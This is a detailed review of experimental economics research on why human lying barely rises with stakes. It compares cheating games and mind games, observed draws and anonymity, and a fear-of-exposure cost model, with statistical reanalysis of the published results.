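Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013) found a much steeper response, although the game, which Kajackaite and Gneezy describe, was unusual. Participants acted as a chief executive reporting a company's quarterly earnings per share. The false report always paid 1.5 Swiss francs, while the truthful one paid between 0.3 and 1.5 francs. Lying rose from 18% to 79% as the gain from it increased from zero to 1.2 francs, so roughly a dollar was enough to get most participants to lie. The 18% presumably includes people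 who misreported when they gained nothing by it, which suggests some false reports had little to do with money.

Kajackaite and Gneezy point to several differences between Gibson and colleagues' experiment and an ordinary cheating game. The business setting may have changed how people saw the decision. Each participant also faced several payoffs for honesty, which made it obvious that the cost of telling the truth was changing. Participants were also told that misreporting earnings was legal, which made lying seem permitted.

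Most experimenters raise the stake by paying more for the winning report, so a liar collects more. Gibson and colleagues instead paid less for the truth and kept the liar's payment at 1.5 francs. If people worry about how much they are seen to collect, that worry would have stayed constant while the temptation grew. Experimenters could help separate these explanations by running a die-roll game in which they cut the honest payoff and tell participants nothing about legality.

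### When another person loses the money

In sender–receiver games, the rules allow senders to lie. Gneezy found in *Deception* that senders were more likely to lie when they stood to gain more, and Kajackaite and Gneezy cite three later papers with the same result (Dreber and Johannesson, 2008; Sutter, 2009; Erat and Gneezy, 2012). The rules of a die-roll game don't give this permission, so a participant who thinks of lying has to decide whether it is safe. Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that participants worry more about this when the prize is $50.

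The experimenter in a sender–receiver game always knows who lied, so a simple version of the exposure explanation predicts that higher payoffs will increase lying only slightly. That prediction may fail because the game permits lying. A sender who chooses a false message from a menu has broken no rule and may not much mind if the experimenter sees the choice. On this reading, people fear detection only because it usually brings blame.

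The receiver's payoff also affects the sender's decision. The sender weighs a personal gain against another participant's loss, and an experimenter can raise the gain without changing the loss. A sender who would not take $10 from someone to earn $1 might do so to earn $10. In an ordinary cheating game, the money comes from a research budget, and few participants are likely to worry about that loss.

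Giving a lie a victim is probably not enough to make people respond to higher stakes. Gneezy and Kajackaite (2020), in *Externalities, stakes, and lying*, multiplied the payoffs by five in a cheating game with recorded draws and found no significant change in reports, even when the lie cost another participant money. But the victim's loss also grew fivefold, so greater sympathy could have offset the greater temptation.

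That kind of offset could also explain a field experiment by Cohn and colleagues (2019), which found that people were more likely to return a lost wallet if it held more money. Deciding whether to return a wallet differs from deciding whether to make a false report in several ways. A finder can keep the wallet without saying anything untrue. The money belongs to a particular person, who loses more when the wallet holds more, whereas a participant in a die-roll game takes money that an institution had already set aside to give away. Returning the wallet also takes some effort, which may seem more worthwhile when there is more to return. The experiment shows that larger sums can make people more reluctant to keep someone else's property, but it does not isolate what they would give up to avoid telling a lie.

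### A trial with $1 and $10

In April 2026, Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo registered a new experiment on this question, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*. They planned to recruit 1,250 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and assign 250 to each of five groups. Two groups would play a die-roll game for real money, one for $1 and the other for $10. Two more would play for hypothetical prizes of the same amounts. The fifth would have no monetary prize, and participants would read that they win if they report the winning number.

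The hypothetical groups could help show how the money itself affects lying. Someone who falsely reports a win for an imaginary $10 gains nothing except the pleasure of winning, so money can't explain any lying in those groups. If lying rises by the same amount for real and imaginary prizes, seeing a larger number may matter more than the chance to collect the money. Gneezy and colleagues also planned to ask participants whether they had lied, and to record whether they clicked the link to the online die. A person who reports a 5 without opening the link probably invented it, although some participants may have a die at home.

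With 250 people per group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points in reported wins, or about 14 points in the share of losers who lie. The pooled within-study slope implies a rise of less than 3 points between $1 and $10, which would take about 7,000 people per group to detect. A flat result would therefore not rule out an effect that small. Gneezy and colleagues planned to finish collecting data on 1 May 2026, and the registry entry, last updated two days earlier, contains no results.

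## What changes when no one could ever expose the lie?

If fear of exposure stops people from lying more as the prize grows, lying should rise with the prize when exposure is impossible. Kajackaite and Gneezy tested this by offering the same four prizes, $1, $5, $20 and $50, in an ordinary cheating game and in a mind game, where a win depends on a number that exists only in the participant's head. Between the $1 and $50 prizes, the implied share of liars went from 10% to 7% in the cheating game and from 18% to 39% in the mind game. This is the main evidence for the exposure explanation, but it is less secure than it looks from those figures.

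### Sixteen groups of 75

The experiment took place at the University of California, San Diego, between January and March 2015. Its 1,200 participants formed 16 groups of 75, and each group played one version of one game for one prize. Participants read the instructions, rolled a die in private, filled in a paper form, and took it to another room to collect their cash.

In the mind game, participants wrote down the number they rolled, then ticked "Yes" or "No" for whether it matched the number they had thought of. A participant could lie by writing down the real roll and falsely ticking "Yes", which nobody could check.

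Kajackaite and Gneezy also ran a variation of each game. In one, participants first spent 15 minutes typing old questionnaires into a spreadsheet, knowing they would not be paid for it, and then played the cheating game. The idea was that people who feel badly treated might feel entitled to cheat. In the other, each participant in the mind game had a partner. A "Yes" gave the prize to the participant and a "No" gave it to the partner. The experimenter paid the same amount either way, so being honest could not save the university money.

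The table shows the share of each group that claimed to have won, with the implied share of liars in brackets. If everyone reported honestly, about 16.7% of each group would claim a win.

| Game | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating game | 25% (10%) | 29% (15%) | 33% (20%) | 23% (7%) |
| Cheating game after the typing task | 32% (18%) | 32% (18%) | 32% (18%) | 29% (15%) |
| Mind game | 32% (18%) | 47% (36%) | 41% (30%) | 49% (39%) |
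| Two-player mind game | 28% (14%) | 29% (15%) | 49% (39%) | 49% (39%) |

People lied more in the mind game. Averaged over the four prizes, the implied share of liars was 13% in the basic cheating game and 31% in the basic mind game. That gap is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Kajackaite and Gneezy had predicted that the two variations, the typing task and the partner, would each increase lying, but neither did.

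The effect of the prize is harder to see in the table, so the researchers used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether an outcome tends to rise from each group to the next when the groups are in order. They found no significant trend in the basic cheating game but a significant one in the basic mind game (p = 0.034). They then combined the two versions of each game, which doubled the size of each group to 150. They again found no significant trend in the cheating games (p = 0.719) but a very clear one in the mind games (p < 0.001).

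### From a difference between games to a fear of exposure

In both games, a participant who loses can gain the same $50 by lying, and the chance of winning honestly is one in six, so a claimed win looks equally lucky to anyone who reads the form. Kajackaite and Gneezy assume that guilt is the same too. If guilt grew with the sum and cancelled the temptation, as earlier researchers had suggested, lying should have stayed flat in the mind game as well. The difference is that nobody can prove a claim false in the mind game. If more money produces more lying only when proof is impossible, the argument goes, then people in the cheating game must have become more worried about exposure as the prize went up.

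If this explanation is right, the gap between the games should also grow with the prize, because people have little to worry about when they lie for $1. With both versions of each game combined, the mind games had 2 more liars per 100 losers than the cheating games when the prize was $1, 9 more at $5, 15 more at $20 and 28 more at $50. If the mind games had made everyone somewhat more willing to lie whatever the prize, the gap would have been similar at all four.

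Kajackaite and Gneezy suggest that students, who are used to earning $1, $5 or even $20 in laboratory experiments, may have found $50 for a lucky number unusual and wondered what would happen if they lied. The lie might have seemed criminal, or like something the experimenters would take the trouble to detect. In the basic cheating game, 17 of the 75 people offered $50 claimed to have won, against the 12.5 expected by chance, so the whole group could have been honest (p = 0.164).

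### Do the two trends differ?

Finding a significant trend in one game but not the other doesn't establish that the trends differ. Even if the prize had the same moderate effect in both games, groups this small could easily produce a significant trend in only one of them by chance. Supporting the exposure explanation requires a direct comparison of the two trends.

Kajackaite and Gneezy test the effect of the prize within each game, but they do not report a test of whether that effect differs between the games. Their only regression on both games together assumes that the effect is the same. Readers can test the difference themselves, because in a group of 75 each published percentage matches only one possible number of winners.

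Write $m_1$ and $m_{50}$ for the shares of claimed wins in the mind game at $1 and $50, and $c_1$ and $c_{50}$ for the same shares in the cheating game. The difference between the two changes is

$$D = (m_{50} - m_1) - (c_{50} - c_1).$$

In the basic games, $D = (0.493 - 0.320) - (0.227 - 0.253) = 0.20$, so claimed wins rose by 20 percentage points more in the mind game. With $n$ people in each group, its standard error is

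$$\sqrt{\frac{m_1(1-m_1)+m_{50}(1-m_{50})+c_1(1-c_1)+c_{50}(1-c_{50})}{n}} = 0.105.$$

The ratio of the difference to its standard error, usually called $z$, is 1.9, just below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to 41 points, so the basic games alone are compatible with either no difference between the trends or a very large one. Combining both versions of each game gives a difference of 22 points with a standard error of 7.6, so $z$ is 2.9 and the interval runs from 7 to 37 points.

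That calculation ignores the groups offered $5 and $20. A second method fits a line through all four groups, treating the steps between successive prizes as equal, and compares the slopes. The next table gives $z$ for both methods.

| Comparison | $1 and $50 only | All four prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mind game against basic cheating game | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Basic mind game against both cheating games | 2.1 | 1.8 |
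| Both mind games against both cheating games | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The evidence is convincing only when it includes the two-player mind game, but a lie in that game also takes money from another participant. No group played a cheating game with this feature. Lying usually rises with the payoff in sender–receiver games, where a lie also has a victim, so the steep rise in the two-player game might have occurred because the lie took money from a partner, rather than because it couldn't be exposed.

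This is less likely because Gneezy and Kajackaite found a flat response in a cheating game with a victim. The combined result is therefore reasonable evidence of a real difference between the games, while the result from the basic pair is suggestive.

### Where the rise happens

As the prize increased to $20, claimed wins rose by similar amounts in the two basic games, from 25% to 33% in the cheating game and from 32% to 41% in the mind game. At $50, claims fell to 23% in the cheating game but rose to 49% in the mind game. Only the $50 results therefore suggest that the prize mattered more in the mind game, and Kajackaite and Gneezy describe the $50 group in the cheating game as apparently an outlier.

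With the variations included, the contrast already appears between $1 and $20. Claimed wins rose by 4 points in the cheating games and by 15 points in the mind games, but the difference between these increases has a $z$ of only 1.5.

The rise in the basic mind game is also uneven. Thirteen more people claimed to have won at $50 than at $1, but the increase had already reached 11 at $5, and claims dipped at $20 before recovering. In the two-player game, claims barely changed between $1 and $5, jumped to 49% at $20, and stayed there at $50. Each percentage has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the basic game's dip from 47% to 41% means very little, and both sets of results could come from the same smooth increase. They could equally come from a single step, in which people won't bother to lie for a dollar but will for some larger amount, after which extra money makes little difference.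 Four prizes and 75 people per group are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Only a minority of people respond to the size of the prize, whatever shape that response takes. If exposure plays no part in the mind game, people lie when the prize outweighs their aversion to lying itself. On that assumption, the basic mind game implies that about 18 of every 100 losers would lie for $1, another 21 would need more than $1 but less than $50, and the other 61 would refuse $50. Different people faced each prize, so the 21 is a net figure and would hide anyone who lies for $1 but not for $50.

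Kajackaite and Gneezy conclude that "for many participants" lying follows a simple comparison of costs and benefits. "Many" here means about a fifth of those who lost. Kajackaite and Gneezy acknowledge that most participants stayed honest and list possible reasons: the prizes were too small, the intrinsic costs of lying are very high, people had a concern that the experiment didn't identify, or they are just unwilling to lie for money. They also asked a seminar audience of more than 100 people about their own attitude to lying, and all but one said they would lie if the benefit outweighed the cost. That is compatible with the experiment if most of the audience had sums well above $50 in mind.

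Based on the contrast between the games, the paper suggests that large incentives might be better where people worry about exposure and the worry grows with the money, and that small incentives might make sense where people have little fear of exposure. The advice about small incentives follows reasonably well from the mind games. The advice about large incentives holds only if large prizes reduce lying in the cheating game, and the drop at $50 wasn't statistically significant.

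### What else the mind game changes

A number in the mind is less definite than a number on a die. A participant who rolls a 4 might remember thinking "3, or maybe 4" and decide that they had chosen 4. Participants can also roll the die before settling on a number. The mind game may therefore let people take the money without feeling that they have quite lied.

In a footnote, Kajackaite and Gneezy accept that self-deception could explain why people lie more in the mind game, but argue that it cannot explain why they lie more for larger prizes. This would be right if self-deception produced the same number of false claims at every prize, but it's easy to construct a case where it doesn't.

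Imagine 100 people who lost, none of whom cares about exposure. Ten would lie for any amount, and 60 never would. The remaining 30 have intrinsic lying costs between $60 and $200 in the cheating game, so only the first ten lie at any prize up to $50. Now suppose that the vagueness of the mind game makes a false claim feel only a quarter as bad. The costs of those 30 people fall to between $15 and $50. Ten people still lie for $1, but 40 lie for $50.

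This example reproduces the main pattern in the data, including the similar rates at $1, without assuming any fear of exposure. When lying is easier to excuse, some people who would otherwise have refused every prize on offer will lie for the larger ones. People may also try harder to convince themselves when more money is available, which would have the same effect. Attributing the difference to exposure requires assuming that, apart from any fear of being exposed, people are equally reluctant to lie in both games, and the experiment can't check that assumption.

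Of the two explanations, only fear of exposure can account for people lying less for $50 than for $20. It can do so if the fear grows faster than the prize, as the authors assume in their utility function. The lack of an excuse in the cheating game can explain why lying stays flat there, but not why it would fall. The fall from 33% to 23% fits the exposure explanation, but a difference of that size between two groups of 75 could easily be chance.

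Forgetting is a weaker alternative explanation. Some people will honestly misremember their number, but this should be about as common for $1 as for $50. The wording of the question is harder to dismiss. In the cheating game, a liar writes down a number that the die did not show, while in the mind game the liar ticks "Yes", which may feel less like making something up. Experimenters could remove this difference by having people in the cheating game tick "Yes" or "No" to say whether they rolled a 5.

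Asking participants what they were afraid of would also have helped. The questionnaire that Kajackaite and Gneezy describe covered gender, age and field of study, so they inferred the fear of exposure from behaviour.

The paper also offers indirect evidence from gender differences. Men were about 10 percentage points more likely than women to claim a win in the cheating games, a significant difference. In the mind games the gap was 6 points and not significant. The paper suggests, after the fact, that women are more averse to risk and so hold back more when a lie might be exposed. But this again compares a significant result with a non-significant one. The 4-point difference between the two gaps is smaller than its standard error of about 5.5 points, so the gender results provide almost no support for the exposure explanation.

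### Coin tosses over the telephone

Kajackaite and Gneezy cite three earlier studies that used a mind game. Jiang (2013) studied the order of the steps, Shalvi and De Dreu (2014) studied whether the hormone oxytocin makes people lie for their group, and Potters and Stoop (2016) studied whether people who cheat in the laboratory also cheat outside it. Kajackaite and Gneezy's 2017 experiment compared a mind game with an ordinary cheating game at several prize levels.

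Kajackaite and Gneezy also point out a result that fits their explanation poorly. In *Representative evidence on lying costs* (2014), Abeler, Becker and Falk telephoned a representative sample of Germans, asked them to toss a coin at home, and paid them according to what they reported. The callers couldn't see the coin, and participants had little reason to suspect that anyone was watching them at home. Kajackaite and Gneezy report that there was very little lying, whereas the exposure explanation would predict a lot.

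Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. One used students in California and the other used ordinary German households, and students tend to claim more than other people. Lying may be harder when talking to someone than when ticking a box on a form. People may also hold themselves to different standards at home than in a laboratory, where the situation is obviously artificial. Kajackaite and Gneezy do not choose between such explanations, and say only that it would be important to understand the contrast.

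The telephone result concerns how much people lie, so it doesn't contradict the claim that they lie more for larger sums when exposure is impossible. But it is evidence against the idea that fear of exposure is the main thing keeping people honest. It is also what we would expect under the rival explanation, because someone who tosses a coin at home can't be exposed but still knows how the coin landed.

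Private rolls could therefore help separate the two accounts. An experimenter could ask people to roll their own die at home and offer some of them $1 and others $50 for reporting a 5. If lying rose with the prize, the safety of the mind game would be enough to explain the San Diego result. If it didn't, the game's vagueness would be the better explanation.

### Few replications

Kajackaite and Gneezy's article has at least 207 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. As of October 2026, however, no published experiment appears to have repeated its central comparison of small and large prizes in both an ordinary cheating game and a mind game, though later work has tested parts of it.

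*On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) reports that the size of the prize made no difference to lying in a die-roll experiment with a broad online sample in the United Kingdom, much as in earlier studies with students. The pattern in the ordinary game therefore isn't limited to students, but the experiment doesn't show whether fear of exposure explains it.

There is also some support from another study for the finding that people lie more in mind games. In *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* (2024), one group of participants made a random draw on their own screens, where the experimenter could see it. Others chose a colour in their heads and then opened one of ten boxes to see whether the colours matched. Observability had a particularly strong effect on cheating, and the article concludes that this makes experiments with observed draws more likely to find no difference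 between treatments. If so, fear of exposure could hide the effects of other changes to a game, as well as changes to the prize. The result is consistent with *Observability and lying* (Fries, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021), which found more broadly that people cheat less when the experimenter can see the draw more easily.

*More is not always better*, a study of survey methods, randomly assigned people to one of two games with a $2 bonus, either predicting a die roll in their heads or trying to roll a six. This design can show whether people cheat more when only they know the prediction, but because the bonus was always $2, it can't show whether the size of the prize affects cheating more in one game than in the other.

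Experiments that record the draws test the opposite case, in which exposure is certain. Le Maux and colleagues had 560 participants in Rennes report a number from 1 to 6 in each of 20 rounds, with a top payoff of €0.60, €6 or €24. People lied much less in the €24 version, which is what we would expect if the fear of exposure grows faster than the money. But in a questionnaire afterwards, they indicated that they had not worried about punishment. If exposure mattered to them, it must have been because they disliked looking dishonest.

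In Gneezy and Kajackaite's recorded game in Berlin, 41% of participants over-reported when the top payoff was €10 and 40% when it was €50. We would expect this lack of change if fear of exposure offset the appeal of more money, but also if neither mattered. The overall rate of lying is harder to square with the exposure explanation, because these participants knew the experimenter could check their reports. In the San Diego cheating game, where nobody could check, only about 7% of losers lied for $50. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the Berlin game let people choose from ten payoffs and tell smaller lies. Still, it's hard to argue that a vague worry about exposure stopped nearly everyone in San Diego when four in ten people in Berlin lied knowing their reports could be checked.

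The coin-toss experiment by Rahwan and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication of the San Diego finding that lying in the mind game rises with the prize. It found a largely flat response, but its repeated tosses and its lottery make it a weak test, so it doesn't refute the San Diego result. Still, no other large mind game has shown lying rising with the prize. The trial that Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo registered in 2026 won't test this either, because none of its groups plays a mind game.

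If the true difference between the games is the 20 points observed in the basic pair, an experiment with 75 people per group has only about an even chance of finding it significant when comparing $1 with $50. A replication with around 160 people in each of four groups, or about 650 in total, would raise that chance to 80%. But first results that only just reach significance are often exaggerated, and if the true difference is 10 points, the replication would need about 2,600 people for the same chance. At up to $50 per claimed win, this would be expensive, which may be partly why nobody seems to have done it.

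## Does it matter who can see the true outcome or the report?

People lie less when the experimenter can check the true outcome, but hiding who made each report appears to change little. "Observable" can describe the outcome or the reporter's identity, and it can also mean that a high report looks suspicious to someone who cannot check it. The mind game only makes checking impossible. Participants in San Diego still handed over a form to collect their cash, so somebody saw each claim and could doubt it.

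If anything, a claimed win deserved more doubt in the mind game than in the cheating game. At $50, 49% of participants in the basic version of the mind game claimed to have won, against 17% expected by chance. If every real winner claimed the prize, about two-thirds of the claims were false, compared with about a quarter in the cheating game with the same prize. People who mainly wanted to avoid a suspicious claim therefore had more reason to hold back in the mind game, at least if they guessed how many others were lying, yet more participants lied in that game. Participants may care more about whether a lie can be proved than whether it is suspected, or they may not think through how a claim will look.

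The next table compares the designs. In this report, *double-blind* means that the experimenters cannot connect a decision with the person who made it.

| Design | Can the experimenter check the draw? | Can the experimenter tell who made the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cheating game | Only by secretly watching | Yes |
| Zurich game with sealed envelopes | Only by secretly watching | No |
| Observed game | Yes | Usually |
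| Double-blind observed game | Yes | No |
| Mind game | No | Yes |

A high report can look suspicious in all five designs, but the experimenter can check whether it is true only when the draw is recorded.

### Recording the draw

In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (2018), Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel tested whether dishonesty changes when experimenters can see the true outcome. In the observed game, participants opened one of ten boxes on a computer screen, which hid the numbers 1 to 10, and the experimenters could see the draw. In the other version, they could not. Le Maux and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that dishonesty was lower in the observed game.

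Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel also found more *partial lies*, which claim more than the truth but less than the maximum, when the experimenter could not check the outcome. Partial lies make sense as a way to avoid suspicion. In the original Zurich game, if everyone who rolled a 5 reported it, at least half of the claims to the top payoff must have been false. Claims of 3 francs or less were rarer than chance would produce, so they would have aroused little suspicion. When a computer has stored the draw, a partial lie offers no such protection, because reporting a 7 after seeing a 3 exposes the liar just as surely as reporting a 10.

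Partial lying also increased when the highest number was less likely to come up. If 20 people in a group of 100 falsely claim the top number and ten others really drew it, two-thirds of the claims are false. If only one other person drew it, 95% are false, so a liar who wants to pass for honest has a stronger reason to claim something lower. The increase is good evidence that people consider how a report will look, but it doesn't show why they care, since someone who feared an investigation would also avoid the most suspicious number.

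Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond ran a similar comparison alongside their meta-analysis and also found less over-reporting when the experimenter could check the draw. Their procedure was double-blind, so the experimenter could tell that somebody had lied but not who. Participants who understood that no individual could be punished still lied less, though some may not have trusted the procedure.

Participants can also fail to notice that a record exists. A computer that displays a number could obviously store it, but people who want the money have a reason not to dwell on that. Another research team removed much of this ambiguity in a die-roll experiment by telling participants that the computer stored the roll but that nobody would check it before paying them. Partial and full lying both disappeared, while a comparison group that rolled a physical die lied about as much as participants in earlier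 experiments. The switch from a die to a screen may have contributed, but the result suggests that a record reduces lying more among people who are fully aware of it than many observed games show.

The strong effect of observability in *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* is harder to interpret. The article presents its observed game and its mind game as separate experiments. If researchers did not randomly assign people to the two games, part of the gap could come from differences in who took part. As in San Diego, the mind game may also have made a lie easier to excuse. Comparing recorded and unrecorded draws avoids this second problem because participants see a definite number in both cases.

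Gerlach and colleagues also note that earlier studies suggest that people lie less when the experimenter can observe the outcome. Comparing experiments that trace lies to individuals with experiments that don't would measure this effect poorly, because it would partly compare sender–receiver games with coin flips and die rolls. The comparison would also include matrix tasks with a hidden code. Participants don't know about the code, so fear of exposure could not explain less lying in those tasks.

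### Hiding the report

Fries and colleagues tested the distinction most directly by varying the visibility of the draw and of the report separately. Participants cheated less when the draw was more observable, but making reports more anonymous did not change the average report.

This does not fit well with the idea that people fear personal consequences. An experimenter can't punish a liar, or think badly of one, without knowing who made the false report, so anonymity should protect a liar much as an unrecorded draw does. But participants in an ordinary laboratory may already feel anonymous, because the person paying them is a stranger who will soon forget them. If so, extra anonymity would make little difference. The average could also have stayed the same because opposite changes cancelled out, for example if more people made the maximum claim while others stopped lying.

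Another team added an onlooker, whose interests matched the sender's, to Gneezy's sender–receiver game. Revealing the sender's identity to the onlooker did not affect lying, and neither did letting the onlooker tell the receiver about the lie. The rules of that game permit lying, so the result is weaker evidence about games whose rules require players to report the true number.

In Rennes, Le Maux and colleagues put participants in groups of five for all 20 rounds. In some groups, the computer told each person after every round what percentage of the other four had reported honestly, so a liar knew that the others would learn of the lie but not who had told it. People in these groups lied slightly more, by between 1 and 4 percentage points depending on the payoff, whereas shame would have made them lie less.

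The same information also told people how common lying was, which may have offset any shame. Without the information, participants who had underestimated their group's dishonesty lied in 13% of the following rounds, and those who had overestimated it lied in 48%. With it, the figures were 28% and 40%. People seem to have moved towards what they learned others were doing. However, the information also changed who fell into each category, so these differences don't isolate its effect.

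### Raising the payoff when there is a record

If cheating barely rises with the payoff because people worry more about exposure when more money is at stake, then raising the payoff should increase lying no more when the experimenter records the draw than when the draw is private. The experimenter can detect every lie about a recorded draw, whereas in a private game players risk exposure only if someone happens to be watching, which is unlikely. Two experiments have raised the payoff in games with recorded draws.

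A discussion paper by Le Maux and colleagues and the article *Are people conditionally honest?* both describe the Rennes experiment, with the same 560 participants, so they count as one piece of evidence. The next table shows how often people reported a higher number than they had seen, and how many participants never did.

| Top payoff | False reports, without information about others | False reports, with information | Participants who never lied |
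|---|---|---|---|
| €0.60 | 32.5% | 33.6% | 35.6% |
| €6 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 30.7% |
| €24 | 20.0% | 22.9% | 48.1% |

Multiplying the payoffs by ten barely changed how much people lied, and multiplying them by a further four cut lying by about a third. Each person made 20 reports, so the number of reports overstates the evidence. In a regression that allows for similarities within groups, lying fell by 10.5 percentage points from the lowest to the highest payoffs, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 19, so the fall is probably real but could be small.

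The expected gain from a lie was also smaller than the top payoff, because the computer drew only one of the 20 rounds for payment. In the €24 version, a participant who saw a 1 and reported a 6 added €20 to that round's payoff but only €1 to expected earnings. In the €0.60 version, the same lie added 2.5 cents to expected earnings.

Le Maux and colleagues tried to keep participants from feeling watched. They told them that their decisions were anonymous and private, that the program could not link answers to identities, and that errors would not be punished. Only one of the 560 participants mentioned feeling observed in the questionnaire afterwards. Others may have had this worry without recognising or mentioning it, but the instructions and questionnaire answers make fear of exposure a less convincing explanation for the fall at €24.

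About 9% of participants gave securing a minimum payoff as another reason for lying. Someone who wants at least €4 has to lie after seeing a 1 in the €6 version but can report the 1 honestly in the €24 version. This motive would make lying fall as payoffs rose, even if no one cared about being exposed.

The Rennes data also suggest that people judged their draw by its rank and largely ignored its value in euros. Participants who saw a 1 lied more often than those who saw a 5, by 29.5 percentage points in the €0.60 version, where an honest 5 paid 40 cents more than an honest 1, and by 28.4 points in the €24 version, where it paid €16 more. If people mainly consider how far their number is from the best one, multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't change that distance, and lying could stay flat even if fear didn't grow to offset the temptation. Kajackaite and Gneezy's game had only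 one winning number, so all losers were equally far from the prize, and rank alone would not explain why the response differed between their two games.

In Berlin, Gneezy and Kajackaite multiplied every payoff by five, raising the top one from €10 to €50. Over-reporting was almost unchanged, at 41% among the 200 people offered the low payoffs and 40% among the 100 offered the high ones. Lying took no money from other participants. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of 11. A decline as large as the one in Rennes is within that range, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

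Higher payoffs may have changed the size of the lies more than their number. At the low payoffs, 30% of the Berlin participants falsely claimed a 10 and 11% told a partial lie. At the high payoffs, the figures were 22% and 18%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but among those who over-reported, the share who told a partial lie rose from 27% to 45%, which was borderline significant. Liars in Rennes also became less likely to claim the maximum as payoffs rose. In the groups without information, 93% of false reports claimed a 6 at the lowest payoffs and 77% did at the highest.

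This matters because a partial lie gives no protection when the experimenter can check the draw. Fear of being identified as a liar could stop people from lying, but it gives someone who has decided to lie no reason to claim an 8 instead of a 10. Participants who claimed an 8 may have felt worse about taking €50 than €40, or they may not have wanted to look greedy. Either motive could limit lying as payoffs rise, and neither depends on exposure. Some participants may also have forgotten that the computer could store their draw, and so felt safer telling a smaller lie.

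It is unclear how many of the senders thought about a record. Gneezy and Kajackaite write that the senders knew the experimenter could later check their reports, but the printed instructions don't mention this. Participants read that their decisions were private and that no other participant would know about them. The 40% rate of lying in Berlin is therefore weaker evidence against the exposure explanation than it would be if the instructions had mentioned the record.

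In the other half of the experiment, each sender had a partner who received €11 minus the reported number, or five times that amount when the payoffs were high. The partner saw the report but did not know how it determined the payments. Gneezy and Kajackaite withheld this so that senders would not try to look honest to their partners, leaving the experimenter as the main audience. At the low payoffs, senders with a partner reported 7.05 on average, compared with 7.78 for people without one. At the high payoffs, the averages were 7.34 and 7.50, and the difference was no longer significant.

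Gneezy and Kajackaite conclude that harming someone else reduces lying only when payoffs are low. As with the two San Diego games, testing this claim requires comparing the changes directly. As payoffs increased, maximum lies rose from 14% to 17% with a partner and fell from 30% to 22% without one. These changes differ by 11 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, which is too imprecise to establish that higher payoffs weaken concern for the partner.

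### Punishment or being thought a liar?

The concern about exposure that Kajackaite and Gneezy describe combines two motives. A participant may fear a penalty, such as losing the payment or being barred from future experiments, or may dislike being thought a liar, even by someone who will do nothing about it. The two motives lead to different predictions when experimenters rule out penalties but keep the record.

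Most of the evidence favours the wish to appear honest over the fear of punishment. Participants lied less in the double-blind experiment by Abeler and colleagues, although nobody could trace a lie to an individual. Lying disappeared when people knew that the computer stored the roll, even though they were told that nobody would verify it before payment. Participants in Rennes were promised that errors would carry no penalty, yet they lied less at the highest payoffs, though that fall has other possible explanations. None of this excludes fear of punishment, because people may doubt an experimenter's promises. The Berlin instructions, for example, warned that anyone who used unauthorised programs would lose their payment. A nervous participant could have taken this as a sign that the experimenters were enforcing rules, although the warning had nothing to do with false reports.

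The anonymity result from Fries and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the reputational explanation, because someone who wants the experimenter to think well of them should care whether the experimenter knows whose report it is. People may instead dislike leaving proof of a lie, whether or not it has their name on it. A record could also make the lie harder to forget or excuse. Part of what looks like concern about reputation would then be concern about self-image. Gneezy and Kajackaite treat the two concerns as separate reasons not to lie, but an experiment that varies only whether a record exists cannot distinguish them.

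The results show that the possibility of proof affects how much people lie. To explain the flat response to payoffs, this effect would also have to grow with the payoff, and none of these experiments tested that by raising the payoff both with and without a record. The flat result in Berlin and the fall in Rennes fit a growing fear of exposure, but they also fit guilt that grows with the sum, a dislike of looking greedy, or a habit of judging a draw by its rank. The evidence that concern about exposure grows with the payoff still comes mainly from the contrast between the San Diego mind game and cheating game.

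## What costs of lying would produce a flat response to stakes?

If everyone had a fixed price for lying, offering more money should produce more lies. Let $X$ be the stake and $C$ a person's intrinsic cost of lying, in dollars. Someone with no other concerns lies when $X > C$, so anyone who would lie for $1 would also lie for $50.

A fixed cost of lying produces a flat response only if almost nobody's cost falls between the smallest prize and the largest. In the basic San Diego cheating game, about 13% of losers lied on average, with no significant trend between $1 and $50. A fixed cost would explain this only if about 13% of people would lie for $1 and the other 87% would refuse to lie for $50. That would be an odd distribution of costs. It would also keep the rate of lying flat in the mind game, because a fixed cost is the same whether the number is on a die or in someone's head.

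Some other cost must therefore be involved, and economists have proposed several.

### Fear that grows faster than the prize

Kajackaite and Gneezy add exposure concern to the fixed cost. In their model, a person lies when

$$X - C - \gamma f(X,d) > 0.$$

Here $d$ is the person's estimate of the chance of exposure, $f$ is the fear, which increases with both the gain and $d$, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the person feels that fear. Kajackaite and Gneezy assume that each extra dollar adds more fear than the one before.

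Suppose the fear of being caught costs everyone $0.02X^2$ dollars when the prize is $X$ dollars. This would be true of participants who expect to lose the prize if caught and think the chance of being caught is 2% for every dollar on offer. Suppose also that, of every 100 losers, 10 have no intrinsic lying cost, 5 have a cost of $3, 5 have a cost of $10, 19 have a cost of $30, and 61 would refuse to lie for $50 even if exposure were impossible.

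| Prize | Cost of fear | Gain left after fear | Liars per 100 losers, with fear | Liars per 100 losers, without fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.02 | $0.98 | 10 | 10 |
| $5 | $0.50 | $4.50 | 15 | 15 |
| $20 | $8 | $12 | 20 | 20 |
| $50 | $50 | $0 | 0 | 39 |

As the payoff grows, lying rises and then falls if people fear exposure, but only rises if they don't. I chose these costs so that the predicted lying would resemble the San Diego results, and they fit the basic cheating game well for payoffs up to $20. They do worse on the mind game, where 36% of losers lied for $5. If fear explains why only 15% lied for $5 in the cheating game, some people must have worried about exposure even at that payoff, so fear has to vary from person to person.

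In this example, a person with an intrinsic cost of $8 lies for any prize between $10 and $40, because a smaller prize isn't worth the lie and a larger one makes the fear too great. As the prize rises, total lying stays flat only if about as many people start lying as stop, which the model doesn't guarantee.

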